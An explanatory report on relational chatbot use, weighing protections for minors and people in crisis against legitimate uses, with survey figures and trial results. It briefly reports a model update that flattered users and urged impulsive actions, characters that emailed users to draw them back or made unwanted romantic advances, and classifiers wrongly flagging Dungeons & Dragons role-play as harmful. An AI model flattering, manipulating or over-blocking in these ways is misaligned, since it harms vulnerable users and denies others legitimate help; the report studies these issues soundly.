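# Relational Chatbots and Vulnerable Users: Protecting Minors and People in Crisis While Keeping Legitimate Uses

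## Relational use of chatbots and the users it can harm

Relational use of a chatbot means using it for friendship, romance, comfort or confiding, regardless of what it was built for. Operators and legislators who limit such use must set rules for everyone, though the same friendly manner can help some users and harm others. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) quotes a user with borderline personality disorder who finds most human conversation exhausting, can rest while talking to a chatbot called Solin, and uses the energy saved to talk to human friends. In the lawsuit *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother alleges that her 14-year-old son grew deeply attached to a chatbot character and withdrew from offline life before he died by suicide. A ban on emotional attachment would have applied to both users. Operators and legislators need a way to distinguish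 such cases, which can look much alike in the chat window.

### Companion apps and general-purpose chatbots

A companion app is a product built and marketed for relational use. Replika and Character.AI are the best known. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that some companion apps have tens of millions of active users. General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are assistants for many tasks, but people form relationships with them too, often without meaning to.

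Pataranutaporn and colleagues collected the 1,506 top-ranked posts from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum with more than 27,000 members, and used a language model to classify them. The partner was ChatGPT or another OpenAI system in 36.7% of posts, compared with 2.6% for Character.AI and 1.6% for Replika. Posters described a relationship that grew unplanned out of practical work in 10.2% of posts, and a deliberate search for a companion in 6.5%. These shares are rough, but they do show that some relationships begin unplanned. Replika's users have their own forum, about five posts in six fit neither description of how the relationship began, and a second language model that repeated the classification agreed only moderately with the first.

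Interviews show that relationships with chatbots can begin with practical requests. One participant in *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026) asked for workout advice, began talking about an unhappy marriage, and ended up in a romance with the chatbot. Another used ChatGPT for legal research and noticed it "sharing more emotional things". A law that covers only products sold as companions will therefore miss many of these relationships, and the operator of a work assistant cannot assume that its users have not formed any.

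### How a language model becomes a companion

Both sorts of product start from a language model, a program that learns to predict the next stretch of text. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* proposes a theory of why such a program comes across as a person. Predicting text well requires imitating the people and fictional characters in it. A chat product has the model continue a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", and later training refines that character without replacing it. Anthropic is unsure how complete the theory is, but if it is roughly right, a chatbot will have a human-like manner even if its developer does not add one.

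The next step is training on human preferences. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and the developer adjusts the model so that highly rated responses become more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to its GPT-4o model on April 25, 2025 that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the score. Together with other changes, this weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when that is untruthful or bad for them. The new version validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. Some expert testers had felt before launch that something was off, but the company released the update because the users who tried it had liked it.

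Then someone writes a persona, the character that the chatbot plays. The persona is usually a block of instructions that the product places before the conversation. On Character.AI, users write the character's description and opening message, add sample conversations, and rate its replies with one to four stars. Users of general-purpose chatbots get a similar result by hand. Members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI advise one another to have the chatbot describe its style once, save the description, and paste it into the settings whenever the chatbot drifts from it.

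The last ingredient is persistent memory, which stores facts from past conversations so that later ones can refer to them. *ZifaMem* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the company ZifaCorp that keeps summaries of each session, records of particular episodes, and a consolidated description of the user. The system raised emotional intelligence scores by 11.4% across four underlying models, compared with giving the model the whole raw chat history. An extra component for tracking emotional states added no measurable improvement. Another language model did the scoring, so the gain shows that replies read as more attuned but doesn't establish whether people felt better.

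In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) discuss the ELIZA effect, the tendency to read more understanding into a program than its workings justify. The effect is named after an early chatbot. Because fluent language ordinarily comes from a mind, people may still have this impression even when they know they are talking to a machine. One forum member wrote, "I know he's not 'real' but I still love him."

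Two apps that run on the same model can respond to a distressed user quite differently, because the persona and memory are part of the app. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) raises this as an objection to safety tests that examine only the model.

### A short chronology

Replika came out in November 2017. Its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, traces it to a chatbot she made from a dead friend's text messages. Two former Google engineers built Character.AI, which opened to the public in September 2022. The first clash with a regulator came in February 2023, when Italy's data protection authority barred Replika from using Italians' data, citing risks to minors and emotionally fragile people. Replika removed erotic conversation within days. Adult users protested, and the company restored the feature for existing customers a few months later.

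The mother in the *Garcia* case sued in October 2024, and Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026. In 2025 other families filed suits over deaths, including one against OpenAI. On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 and introduce a new age-checking system, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Fortune*. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, dates the change to November 25; until then, teenagers had a restricted version with a two-hour daily limit. In 2026 US state legislatures took the lead with laws written specifically for companion chatbots. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, citing its costs and potential liabilities from litigation.

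### Three kinds of vulnerability

A vulnerable user is someone at higher risk than most people of harm from relational use. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) lists children, older adults, patients, people with disabilities and people in a mental-health crisis, among others, and adds that grief, illness or money trouble can make almost anyone vulnerable for a while. The list is sensible but gives operators little help in identifying these users. Grouping them by the signs that would reveal their vulnerability is more useful for that purpose.

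**Age** is the easiest to define. It is a fact that a document can prove, and the operator does not have to keep checking it. Age assurance is any method of finding out whether a user is a minor, from asking for a birthdate to checking an identity document. Age prediction is a type of age assurance in which a model infers age from account data and behaviour. An operator can use either before the first conversation, and so can protect a minor who has shown no sign of trouble.

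**A present crisis** can begin and pass within an evening, so no check at sign-up will catch it. The signs appear in conversation and may indicate suicidal ideation (thoughts of suicide without a plan) or suicidal planning (thoughts that include a method, means or time). They are often scattered. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a request that looks ordinary by itself can mean something else after earlier signs of distress, which may be in a different conversation. The company now keeps short notes on such signs for a limited time. Once the operator has spotted a crisis, it usually responds with a crisis referral, a reply that directs the user to a hotline, a clinician or another person who can help.

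**Lasting conditions and circumstances** are the hardest to see. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) explains the risks to particular groups. People with depression may become dependent or have thoughts of self-harm reinforced. A dismissive reply can deepen hopelessness in people with post-traumatic stress or delay their seeking help, and a chatbot may encourage the restrictive habits of people with eating disorders. Bengio and colleagues cite research suggesting that chatbots might amplify delusional thinking in people already vulnerable to it. Isolation can also put people at risk, even if they have no illness.

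Operators have to infer loneliness from patterns over weeks or rely on what users choose to disclose, because no document certifies it and often no single message reveals it. Heavy use is one clue. The New York Times reported that, in research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. But Bengio and colleagues note that existing vulnerabilities tend to drive heavier use, so heavy use may be a symptom as much as a cause. The idea of a company inferring a diagnosis from private conversations is also uncomfortable. Safeguards that apply to everyone are an attractive way to protect lonely users because they work without identifying anyone.

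The groups overlap. An isolated 14-year-old with suicidal thoughts belongs to all three, but a correct age check would show only that the user is a minor.

### Reliance, overreliance and harm

Emotional reliance is turning to a chatbot repeatedly for comfort or to manage feelings. It is not harmful in itself. The user who talks to Solin, for example, benefits from the conversations and still has human friends. Reliance becomes emotional overreliance when it is hard to stop, displaces relationships with other people, or leads the user to let the chatbot make important judgments. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about romance with AI, found people asking for advice on cutting down, including in a post titled "How to stop using c.ai to cope?"

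Relational harm is a bad outcome that arises within or through a user's relationship with a chatbot. A bad state of mind that the user merely brings to the conversation does not count. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this case and distinguishes harm, which is a result of using a chatbot, from overreliance, which is a way of using one. Either can occur without the other.

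They tested the distinction on 114 transcripts donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. Coders found at least one behaviour related to overreliance in 63.2% of the transcripts and observable harm in 10.5%. The first figure is less serious than it sounds, because the two most common of the 14 behaviours, sharing one's private life and treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, made up over 60% of all instances, and the second includes things as mild as asking a character about its "life as a spy". Only five transcripts included users saying that they had no need to talk to others. The behaviour was also concentrated, with 60.7% of all marked turns coming from five transcripts.

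The sample has no minors, and the researchers excluded transcripts that were only role-play, so it provides little evidence about teenagers on Character.AI. For adults, it supports fairly well the researchers' main recommendation, which is to use graduated responses and to respond to recurring patterns instead of single remarks.

### The two errors

Over-restriction is limiting someone who was in no danger, or whom the chatbot was helping. Under-restriction is failing to limit someone who was at risk. *ComBodied Agents* warns against over-restriction when it says that "protection should not become paternalism". Under-restriction can end in a death, and it leaves a public record of lawsuits and news reports. Over-restriction leaves hardly any record, because people who lose a source of comfort seldom sue. The forum posts give some idea of what users could lose, since 25.4% described a clear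 net benefit and 3.0% described net harm. However, people whom a chatbot has badly hurt are unlikely to post in a forum for those happy in their chatbot relationships, so the ratio cannot be applied to users in general.

Every method of finding vulnerable users misses some of them, flags people who are not vulnerable, or does both. A footnote in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of its users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, 1,500 of every million users would be at risk. A hypothetical detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would find 1,350 people at risk, miss 150, and flag 9,985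 who are not at risk. Only about one in eight of its flags would be correct.

Whether a false alarm is acceptable depends on the response it triggers. Showing a hotline number to someone who doesn't need it causes brief irritation, but locking that person out of a companion chatbot they have used for two years may do real damage. Weak evidence can therefore justify a light measure, while a heavy measure needs better evidence or an easy way to reverse it.

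Setting limits with both errors in view takes a series of steps:

1. Learn what people seek from the chatbot, and what studies and documented deaths show about benefit and harm.
2. Identify the design features that deepen attachment, and change those that can be changed for everyone.
3. Choose what to restrict beyond that, and for whom.
4. Tell minors from adults.
5. Recognise users in crisis and answer them.
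6. Build a restricted mode for teenagers, a version with some relational features or content switched off, and test it.
7. Plan how to change or withdraw a companion to which people are attached.
8. Check each of these choices against what the law requires.

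## What people seek from chatbot relationships

Anyone planning to limit relational use of chatbots needs to know how many people would lose something and what they would lose. Published estimates of how many US teenagers use chatbots this way range from 12% to 72%, mostly because researchers counted different things.

### Why the surveys disagree

In *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, Robb and Mann (2025) found that 72% of 1,060 US teenagers aged 13 to 17 had used an AI companion. They wrote the report for Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns on children and technology and recommends that nobody under 18 use companions. The teenagers first read a definition of companions as "digital friends or characters" they could text or talk with at any time, including to talk through feelings or role-play with fictional characters. ChatGPT and Claude counted if teenagers treated them as companions.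 The teenagers then answered the question "How often do you interact with AI companions?" The 72% includes anyone who had done so even once, so it combines teenagers who had briefly role-played with a fictional character and those who confided in a chatbot every night. Of the full sample, 52% used companions at least a few times a month.

The 12% figure comes from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation. It surveyed 1,458 teenagers in autumn 2025 for *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), and asked those who used chatbots whether they had ever used them for particular purposes. Of these users, 18% said they had used chatbots to "get emotional support or advice", which is 12% of all teenagers. Among all teenagers, 16% said they had used chatbots for casual conversation.

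The two surveys' results agree where their questions overlap. Robb and Mann also asked "Which of the following describes how you use or view AI companions?", and 12% of all teenagers surveyed chose emotional or mental health support. A third chose at least one social use: 18% practised conversation, 12% role-played, 9% considered the chatbot a friend or best friend, and 8% used it for romance or flirting. More teenagers (46%) saw companions as a tool or program.

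The 72% figure is probably too high, even as an estimate of how many teenagers have ever tried a companion. Pew found a few months later that only 64% of teenagers used any chatbot at all, and companion users should be a subset of that group. Robb and Mann acknowledge that some respondents may have counted homework help as companion use. About a third of their sample also came from a panel that was not randomly recruited. But Pew asked whether teenagers "ever use" a chatbot, which may have missed some who tried one and stopped.

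A third survey, Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), covered 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. It counted search summaries, image generators and writing assistants as AI, as well as chatbots. Of the children who used any of these, 37% had used AI for "discussing your feelings or personal problems". That is about 32% of all the children, nearly three times Pew's figure, even though the sample included younger children, who do this less. But a child can discuss a problem with ChatGPT without thinking of the reply as emotional support, and the 37% includes children who do it less than once a month. Only 13% of AI users did it weekly or more. Some of the gap may reflect growth over the six months between the surveys, but the questions differ too much to tell.

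Adults report less of this use. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, one in ten used chatbots for emotional support. The Next Web (2026) gives Pew's figure for companionship as 4%, so at least 6% of adults get emotional support from a chatbot without reporting that they use it for companionship. Among adults under 30, one in five get emotional support from chatbots, according to a chart from the same survey, Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

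| Survey | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robb and Mann, ages 13–17, spring 2025 | Any interaction with an AI companion, ever | 72% of all |
| Robb and Mann | Using companions for emotional or mental health support | 12% of all |
| McClain and colleagues, ages 13–17, autumn 2025 | Ever getting emotional support or advice from a chatbot | 12% of all; 18% of chatbot users |
| Common Sense Media, ages 9–17, March 2026 | Ever discussing feelings or personal problems with AI | 37% of AI users; about 32% of all |
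| Common Sense Media | Would go to an AI chatbot first about feelings or personal problems | 5% of all |
| Pew Research Center, adults, February 2026 | Using chatbots for emotional support | 10% of all |

### Measuring demand before restricting it

A survey meant to inform a restriction should ask whether people do what the rule would forbid, how often they do it, and where they would go instead. For example, someone drafting a ban on romantic role-play for teenagers needs the 8% figure, not the 72% figure.

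In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey of children aged 9 to 17, about 32% had talked with AI about feelings, and about 11% did so at least weekly. When asked "who would you ask or chat with first" about feelings, 56% chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% an AI chatbot. A ban would inconvenience some of the children who have ever had such a conversation, but the 5% who would go to a chatbot first probably have the most to lose.

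Some groups of children are also overrepresented among those 50. An AI chatbot was the first choice of 14% of children who often feel lonely, compared with 3% of those who hardly ever or never do. It was the first choice of 16% of children who rated their happiness at 6 or lower out of 10, compared with 2% of the happiest. McClain and colleagues found that 21% of Black teenagers had sought emotional support or advice from a chatbot, compared with 8% of White teenagers. Isolated children could lose a good deal from a ban that has little effect on the average child, but they are also among those a ban is meant to protect.

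Operators also have conversation logs, which avoid the problem of teenagers under-reporting what embarrasses them. But sorting logs automatically introduces other errors. Blake, Carter and Velloso (2026) point out in *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* that Anthropic's classifiers often labelled *Dungeons & Dragons* role-play as harmful content. An operator should have people read a sample of conversations before trusting the automated totals.

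### How young people use Character.AI

Blake and colleagues, at the University of Sydney, studied how young people use chatbots when no adult has set the task. They spent eight months observing Character.AI's official server on Discord, a group-chat platform. They then analysed 4,172 posts in which members introduced themselves, and 148 posts by under-18s about characters, complaints and feature requests. Half of the members who introduced themselves gave an age between 13 and 17 and a third gave no age, so minors made up three-quarters of those who gave one. Women and non-binary people made up 62%, though the researchers counted anyone with pronouns other than "she/her" or "he/him" as non-binary. Among the minors, 59% had created at least one character.

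The researchers sorted what these users were after into three kinds of engagement:

- **Restoration** is seeking comfort, reassurance or release, for example by venting to a favourite character after a bad day.
- **Exploration** is making and discovering things, such as writing a story with the chatbot or testing how a character reacts.
- **Transformation** is working out who one is or what an experience meant, for example by talking to a version of oneself.

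One person can use chatbots in all of these ways. A 14-year-old made characters for role-play, went to them at other times "to rant and vent", and sometimes "created chaos with them". Users also tended to switch characters as their favourite shows and games changed, unlike the usual picture of a teenager devoted to a single artificial friend.

The characters varied as much as the users' reasons, and Blake and colleagues describe seven types. A Soother comforts, a Narrator runs a story with many characters, and a Trickster offers taboo jokes and mischief. An Icon copies a celebrity or fictional hero, and a Dark Soul brings a troubled, often tearful plot. A Proxy stands in for someone the user knows, and a Mirror is a version of the user.

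The study is good evidence of what kinds of use exist, but not of how common each one is. People who join a product's Discord server are enthusiasts, their ages are unverified, and those in serious trouble may not post about it. The posts were also collected before Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors.

### What each use offers, and what could replace it

**Play and fiction** are probably the largest category. When Robb and Mann asked companion users for up to three reasons for using them, 30% chose entertainment and 28% curiosity about the technology, while fewer than one in ten chose feeling less lonely. On Character.AI, young people ran a troupe of travelling actors, a summer camp and a bakery staffed by soldiers from *Call of Duty*. Some of the play was violent or rude, and some was sad because the users wanted a story that would make them cry. A total ban would take away a story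 partner that answers at once and accepts any premise, though video games, fan fiction and role-playing with friends are ready substitutes for most people. Character.AI planned to offer minors videos, stories and streams with characters in place of open-ended chat.

**Venting** is harder to replace. In *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026) studied Reddit discussions and found that people take their troubles to general-purpose chatbots because they are always available, allow anonymity, do not judge, and spare other people the burden of listening. Young people on Character.AI made "comfort bots" for break-ups, period pain, exam nerves and moving house. A diary is just as private but cannot answer, and a friend may be asleep or may be the person the user is upset with. Crisis lines are meant for more serious problems than annoyance with a sister. A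 ban would inconvenience most children, who have an adult or a friend they would rather talk to, but those without such a person would lose much more.

**Rehearsing a hard conversation** means practising what to tell a parent, a boss or an ex before doing it for real. Huang and colleagues found adults doing this, and 40% of the young AI users in Common Sense Media's 2026 survey had practised conversations or social skills. A drama teacher, counsellor or patient friend can play the other part, but few people have one on call. This use is easy to preserve because it only needs a chatbot that will play a role for twenty minutes, without affection, a lasting persona or memory of earlier conversations. A ban on all relational use would remove it unnecessarily unless the ban included a narrow exception.

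**Exploring identity** often requires privacy. Users on Character.AI made copies of themselves, sometimes with superpowers, and one made a therapist character for transgender people who are not out. Youth groups and online communities can help with the same questions and include people who have faced them. But other members can see who joins, so these groups are a poor substitute for a teenager who fears discovery at home. The chatbots were uneven in this role, and users complained that characters got their gender wrong or professed love for them after they had said they were gay or asexual.

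**Company** matters most to people who have trouble getting it elsewhere. Among young AI users, 48% of those who find it hard to make friends had discussed feelings or problems with AI, compared with 31% of those who make friends easily. The evidence for disabled and bereaved people is mostly individual testimony, such as that of the user with borderline personality disorder who rests by talking to Solin. None of the three surveys of young people gives separate figures for either group. Some grieving people use "griefbots", which imitate someone who has died. Support groups, befriending schemes and bereavement counselling offer human company, but they can require travel, energy, money or a long wait, so someone who is housebound or awake with grief at 3 a.m. has no ready substitute for a chatbot.

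**Romance and sex** get the most attention, but they are a smaller part of what people seek than that attention suggests. *Me and My Bot* (Fabes, 2026) used three language models to classify 5,504 posts from Reddit forums about companion apps. Only 45% concerned the poster's own relationship with a chatbot, even though the search terms favoured words like "soulmate" and "attached". Among the 970 posts mainly about the relationship itself, companionship and romance each made up about 46% and sexual content 8%. Posts are an imperfect guide, since people may do things in private that they would not post about. Adults who want erotic fiction or a date can find either elsewhere, but an adult who loves a particular character cannot replace it, and a ban would end what that person experiences as a relationship.

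Sexual role-play with minors, by contrast, is not a legitimate use, so banning it calls for no substitute. Many young people on Character.AI were asking for less romance anyway. They described a foster-father character who kept touching a 16-year-old character, and sibling characters who tried to kiss them. One wished that a chatbot would ask for consent before starting a romance. Others objected to filters that blocked scenes of dragons attacking villages. At least some of these users would welcome a rule that stopped characters from making advances but allowed fantasy violence.

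### What parents see

Parents are often the ones who ask for restrictions, and their view of what young people want from chatbots differs from their children's. *What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026) compares 1,489 posts from two Reddit forums for teenagers with 139 from six forums for parents, all about young people's use of AI companions and dated January 2023 to July 2026. A language model selected and labelled the relevant posts, and the researchers checked both steps against human coders.

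| Share of posts mentioning | Teenagers' forums | Parents' forums |
|---|---|---|
| Use for emotional support or advice | 31% | 19% |
| Use for romance or sex | 25% | 36% |
| Emotional support as a benefit | 27% | 5% |
| Sexual or age-inappropriate content as a risk | 6% | 47% |
| Attachment and dependence as a risk | 19% | 16% |

Berkane and colleagues attribute the pattern to what parents can notice. Parents can see hours of late-night chatting without reading the conversation, and a sexual message stands out when they read the log. Venting about a friend looks like any other chat, so parents miss it. The strategies parents described fit this explanation. They restricted use (39%) or supervised it (37%), but rarely joined in (3%).

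Another explanation is that parents post when something has frightened them. A mother who finds her son complaining to ChatGPT about a teacher has little reason to ask strangers for advice. The parents and teenagers also came from different families, and 139 posts is a small sample. But Pew surveyed parents and teenagers from the same households, and its results also suggest that parents miss a good deal of their teenagers' chatbot use. In that survey, 51% of parents thought their teenager used chatbots, while 64% of teenagers said they did. Emotional support was the only use on Pew's list that most parents opposed (58% against, 18% in favour).

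A legislator who hears mainly from parents is therefore likely to write rules about sexual content. Such rules are well founded, but they would not address attachment, the risk teenagers raised most often, or reflect how many teenagers value the emotional support.

### Wanting, choosing on reflection, and benefiting

Operators can easily measure how long people spend with a chatbot, but long hours don't prove that it is good for them or that it is addictive. People want a chatbot, in the simplest sense, when they keep returning to it. They choose it on reflection if they would still approve of their use after thinking calmly about it and the alternatives. They benefit if it leaves them better off than what they would have done instead.

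Heavy use is imperfect evidence that people want to use a chatbot, because Character.AI had characters email users to draw them back. It also does not show whether people approve of their own use. One teenager on the Discord server had developed a character whose plot "ended up being 3 books long", had written all three, and seems glad of the time spent. The Reddit user who asked "How to stop using c.ai to cope?" wants to stop, but may have spent just as many hours on the app.

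Asking people how they would manage without AI is more informative, though the answers need careful interpretation. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 20% of young AI users said a month without AI would be hard, as did 42% of those who used it daily. Zimmermann treats the 42% figure as a warning in *New youth research identifies signs of AI dependency*. But most daily users did not expect any difficulty, and the question covered every use of AI, including homework. People find it hard to give up useful things as well as harmful ones.

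People can also disapprove of a practice that is common around them. In a poll on the Character.AI server about the youngest age at which someone should use the app unsupervised, 57% of about 4,000 voters chose 17, though many members were younger. The voters' ages are unknown, and adults had a reason to want minors gone, since they blamed new safety filters for limiting their own stories. An operator could get better evidence by asking users, outside the chat, whether they would like to use the chatbot more, less or about the same. The operator could also let users set a limit and see whether they keep to it. A 13-year-old's answer is still useful, though it should carry less weight than an adult's.

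Users who approve of a chatbot may not benefit from it, because people can be wrong about what helps them. Robb and Mann found that 39% of teenage companion users said they had applied social skills practised with a companion in real life, most often starting conversations. That is encouraging, but the survey had no comparison group, and teenagers generally get better at starting conversations as they grow up, even without a chatbot.

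## What studies and deaths show about benefit and harm

Researchers cannot observe how a chatbot user would have fared without the chatbot, so the strongest studies assign people at random to a chatbot or to something else. With enough people, the groups start out much alike, and a later difference between them probably comes from the assignment. Studies of people who choose how much to use a chatbot are weaker, because heavy users differ from light users in other ways too. Single cases are the weakest evidence about users in general, but they can reveal dangers that no ethics board would let researchers create.

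### Relief after a conversation

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) describes several experiments on short-term relief from loneliness. In one, adults recruited online rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after spending 15 minutes on an activity. The chatbot used in the experiment ran on a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 and played a talkative companion called Jessie.

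| Activity | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with the AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | 0.25 |
| Chatting with another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | 0.24 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | 0.11 (not significant) |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | −0.15 |

The effect size d is the change divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores spread. With a d of 0.25, someone who began in the middle of the group would end up less lonely than about 60% of the group had been at the start. That is a small improvement, though a reasonable one for 15 minutes.

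The chatbot did about as well as a human stranger, but with around 50 people per group, the study would probably not detect a difference smaller than half a standard deviation. The chatbot's advantage over YouTube is also uncertain. Loneliness fell by 6.8 points in the chatbot group and 3.1 in the YouTube group. Only the first fall was statistically significant, but that doesn't prove that the two falls differ. The researchers excluded about half of their 601 recruits, mostly for failing a comprehension question, but the results held when they included them.

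Their next experiment ran for a week, which gives a better idea of how long the relief lasts. Each day, 314 people chatted for 15 minutes with a version of Jessie that ran on GPT-4 and remembered earlier conversations, while 362 others only reported how lonely they felt. Chatting lowered average loneliness from 36.6 to 30.7 (d = 0.20), and on four of the seven days the chatbot users were significantly less lonely after their chat than the comparison group. But loneliness gradually fell in both groups over the week, and no faster among chatbot users. De Freitas (2026) acknowledges in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* that the benefit does not build up from one session to the next.

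A third experiment, with 1,381 people, tested why chatbots reduce loneliness. Everyone used the same GPT-4 model, but with different instructions. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points among those who talked to a caring companion (d = 0.30) and by 2.1 among those who talked to a formal assistant (d = 0.07). It did not fall among those whose chatbot would help only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. The gap between the companion and this last chatbot was 0.50 standard deviations. Companion users also felt more "heard" (71 out of 100, against 25 for the assistant), and this feeling accounted for more of the drop in loneliness than the chatbot's competence did. Making a chatbot cold to discourage attachment would probably remove most of this benefit too.

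People who answer the same loneliness questions twice within half an hour may guess what the researchers hope to find. De Freitas and colleagues ran a further experiment that asked about loneliness only after the chat, and the effect remained. Participants could still have guessed the aim, though, because they knew they had just spent 15 minutes with something meant to be good company.

### Effects over several weeks

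A chatbot may relieve loneliness briefly without reducing it over time. To test whether the immediate benefit lasts with daily use, Li, in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to text a fellow student, chat with a supportive AI "friend", or write a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks. According to a University of British Columbia summary, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), only the students who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 9% in the group that texted a person.

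De Freitas, whose own experiment found chatbots and strangers about equally good at reducing loneliness, objects that the student pairs had met briefly in person beforehand and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier sessions. Both objections are fair. The first also helps explain why a person might be better company over time, since another new student can introduce someone to friends or join them for lunch. The two sets of results are compatible anyway, because De Freitas's experiment measured loneliness minutes after a chat and the student study measured it after two weeks.

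*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 US adults to either chat with the companion app Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in social health (satisfaction with friends, family and community), or in how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. Replika users reported a greater wish for company and support after one and two weeks, but this difference had disappeared by the third week.

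The paper gives no effect size for the null results, and the trial was too small to rule out modest effects. With 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, it had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.45 standard deviations, which is larger than the relief De Freitas and colleagues measured right after a chat. Replika could have helped or harmed people by as much as that relief without the trial detecting it, but a large effect on the average user over three weeks is unlikely.

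Four weeks after the trial, 22% of the Replika group who answered a follow-up survey said they had kept using the app, compared with 62% who had kept playing the word games. Guingrich and Graziano also grouped Replika users by loneliness, self-esteem, mental health and similar traits, and found that the 31 more vulnerable users reported no greater social impact than the other 47. But these people were paid to try Replika, and most had not been looking for a companion, so the results provide little evidence about people who seek one out, such as after a divorce.

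Users who saw Replika as more human-like reported a greater effect on their relationships. Guingrich and Graziano call this a possible cause for concern, though the reported effect was mostly positive. These users' scores on the separate social health scale did not change accordingly, so they may have been describing their feelings about Replika more than any change in their social lives.

The largest trial came from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. OpenAI says it was meant to test how features such as a chatbot's personality and voice affect loneliness, social contact, emotional dependence and problematic use. For 28 days, 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. In Guingrich and Graziano's summary, participants ended slightly less lonely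 but also socialised slightly less with other people, with a coefficient of −0.02. Those who spent longer with ChatGPT were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more, but these links were also small, with coefficients no larger than 0.06.

The link between long hours and loneliness is only a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk beyond the daily minimum, though people often cite it as an experimental finding. The overall fall in loneliness is also hard to interpret, because every group used ChatGPT. In the week-long experiment with Jessie, people who only filled in a daily survey became less lonely too.

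Some smaller trials also had favourable results. Guingrich and Graziano describe a five-week study of 149 people in which those encouraged to talk to chatbots about personal matters became more attached to the chatbots, but not more dependent on them, and came to enjoy spending time with other people more. De Freitas cites a six-week study in which students given a wellness-oriented companion had better well-being than students without it. Having no app is a weak comparison, and a wellness product differs considerably from a romantic character.

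Using a chatbot for a few minutes a day over a few weeks seems to do most adults little lasting good or harm. These trials don't show what happens to people who choose a companion themselves and spend hours a day with it for a year.

### A year on Character.AI

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses that question more directly. The team, led from Stanford University, surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI, 439 of whom responded again about a year later. They measured engagement by how large a place chatbots had in a person's daily life, how far the person used them for companionship, and how much the person confided in them. They measured well-being with six questions about matters such as life satisfaction, loneliness and social support.

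People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to do so a year later, and also used them more for companionship by then. Those who were more engaged at the follow-up had slightly lower well-being, even after the researchers adjusted for well-being at the start. Zhang and colleagues tested whether displacement could explain this, meaning that time with chatbots replaces time with people. The calculation has three steps, here with the figures for intensity of use:

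1. People whose engagement was one standard deviation higher spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person.
2. People who spent one standard deviation more time with others had well-being 0.14 standard deviations higher.
3. Multiplying the two gives the part of the link that runs through in-person time: −0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02.

The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.05 to −0.01, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But the spread of answers implies that one standard deviation of well-being is roughly 1.4 points on the study's seven-point scale, so the displacement path amounts to only about 0.03 of a point, which is too small a change to notice in a friend.

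However, a small average effect is compatible with large effects on a few users. If greater engagement lowered well-being by one standard deviation in one user in fifty and did nothing to the rest, the average would also be −0.02. The figure is therefore evidence against displacement seriously harming the typical user, but it doesn't show that every user is safe. Operators also can't use it to estimate how much a time limit would help, because it describes differences between people, not what happens when someone cuts down.

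Zhang and colleagues' estimates don't support their claim that lower in-person contact "mainly explained" the link between chatbot use and well-being. Lower contact may account for about a quarter or a third of the link. The remaining association between engagement and well-being was −0.06, more than twice the size of the path through lower contact. It was not statistically significant in the full sample, but among the 331 people who still used chatbots it was −0.11 and significant.

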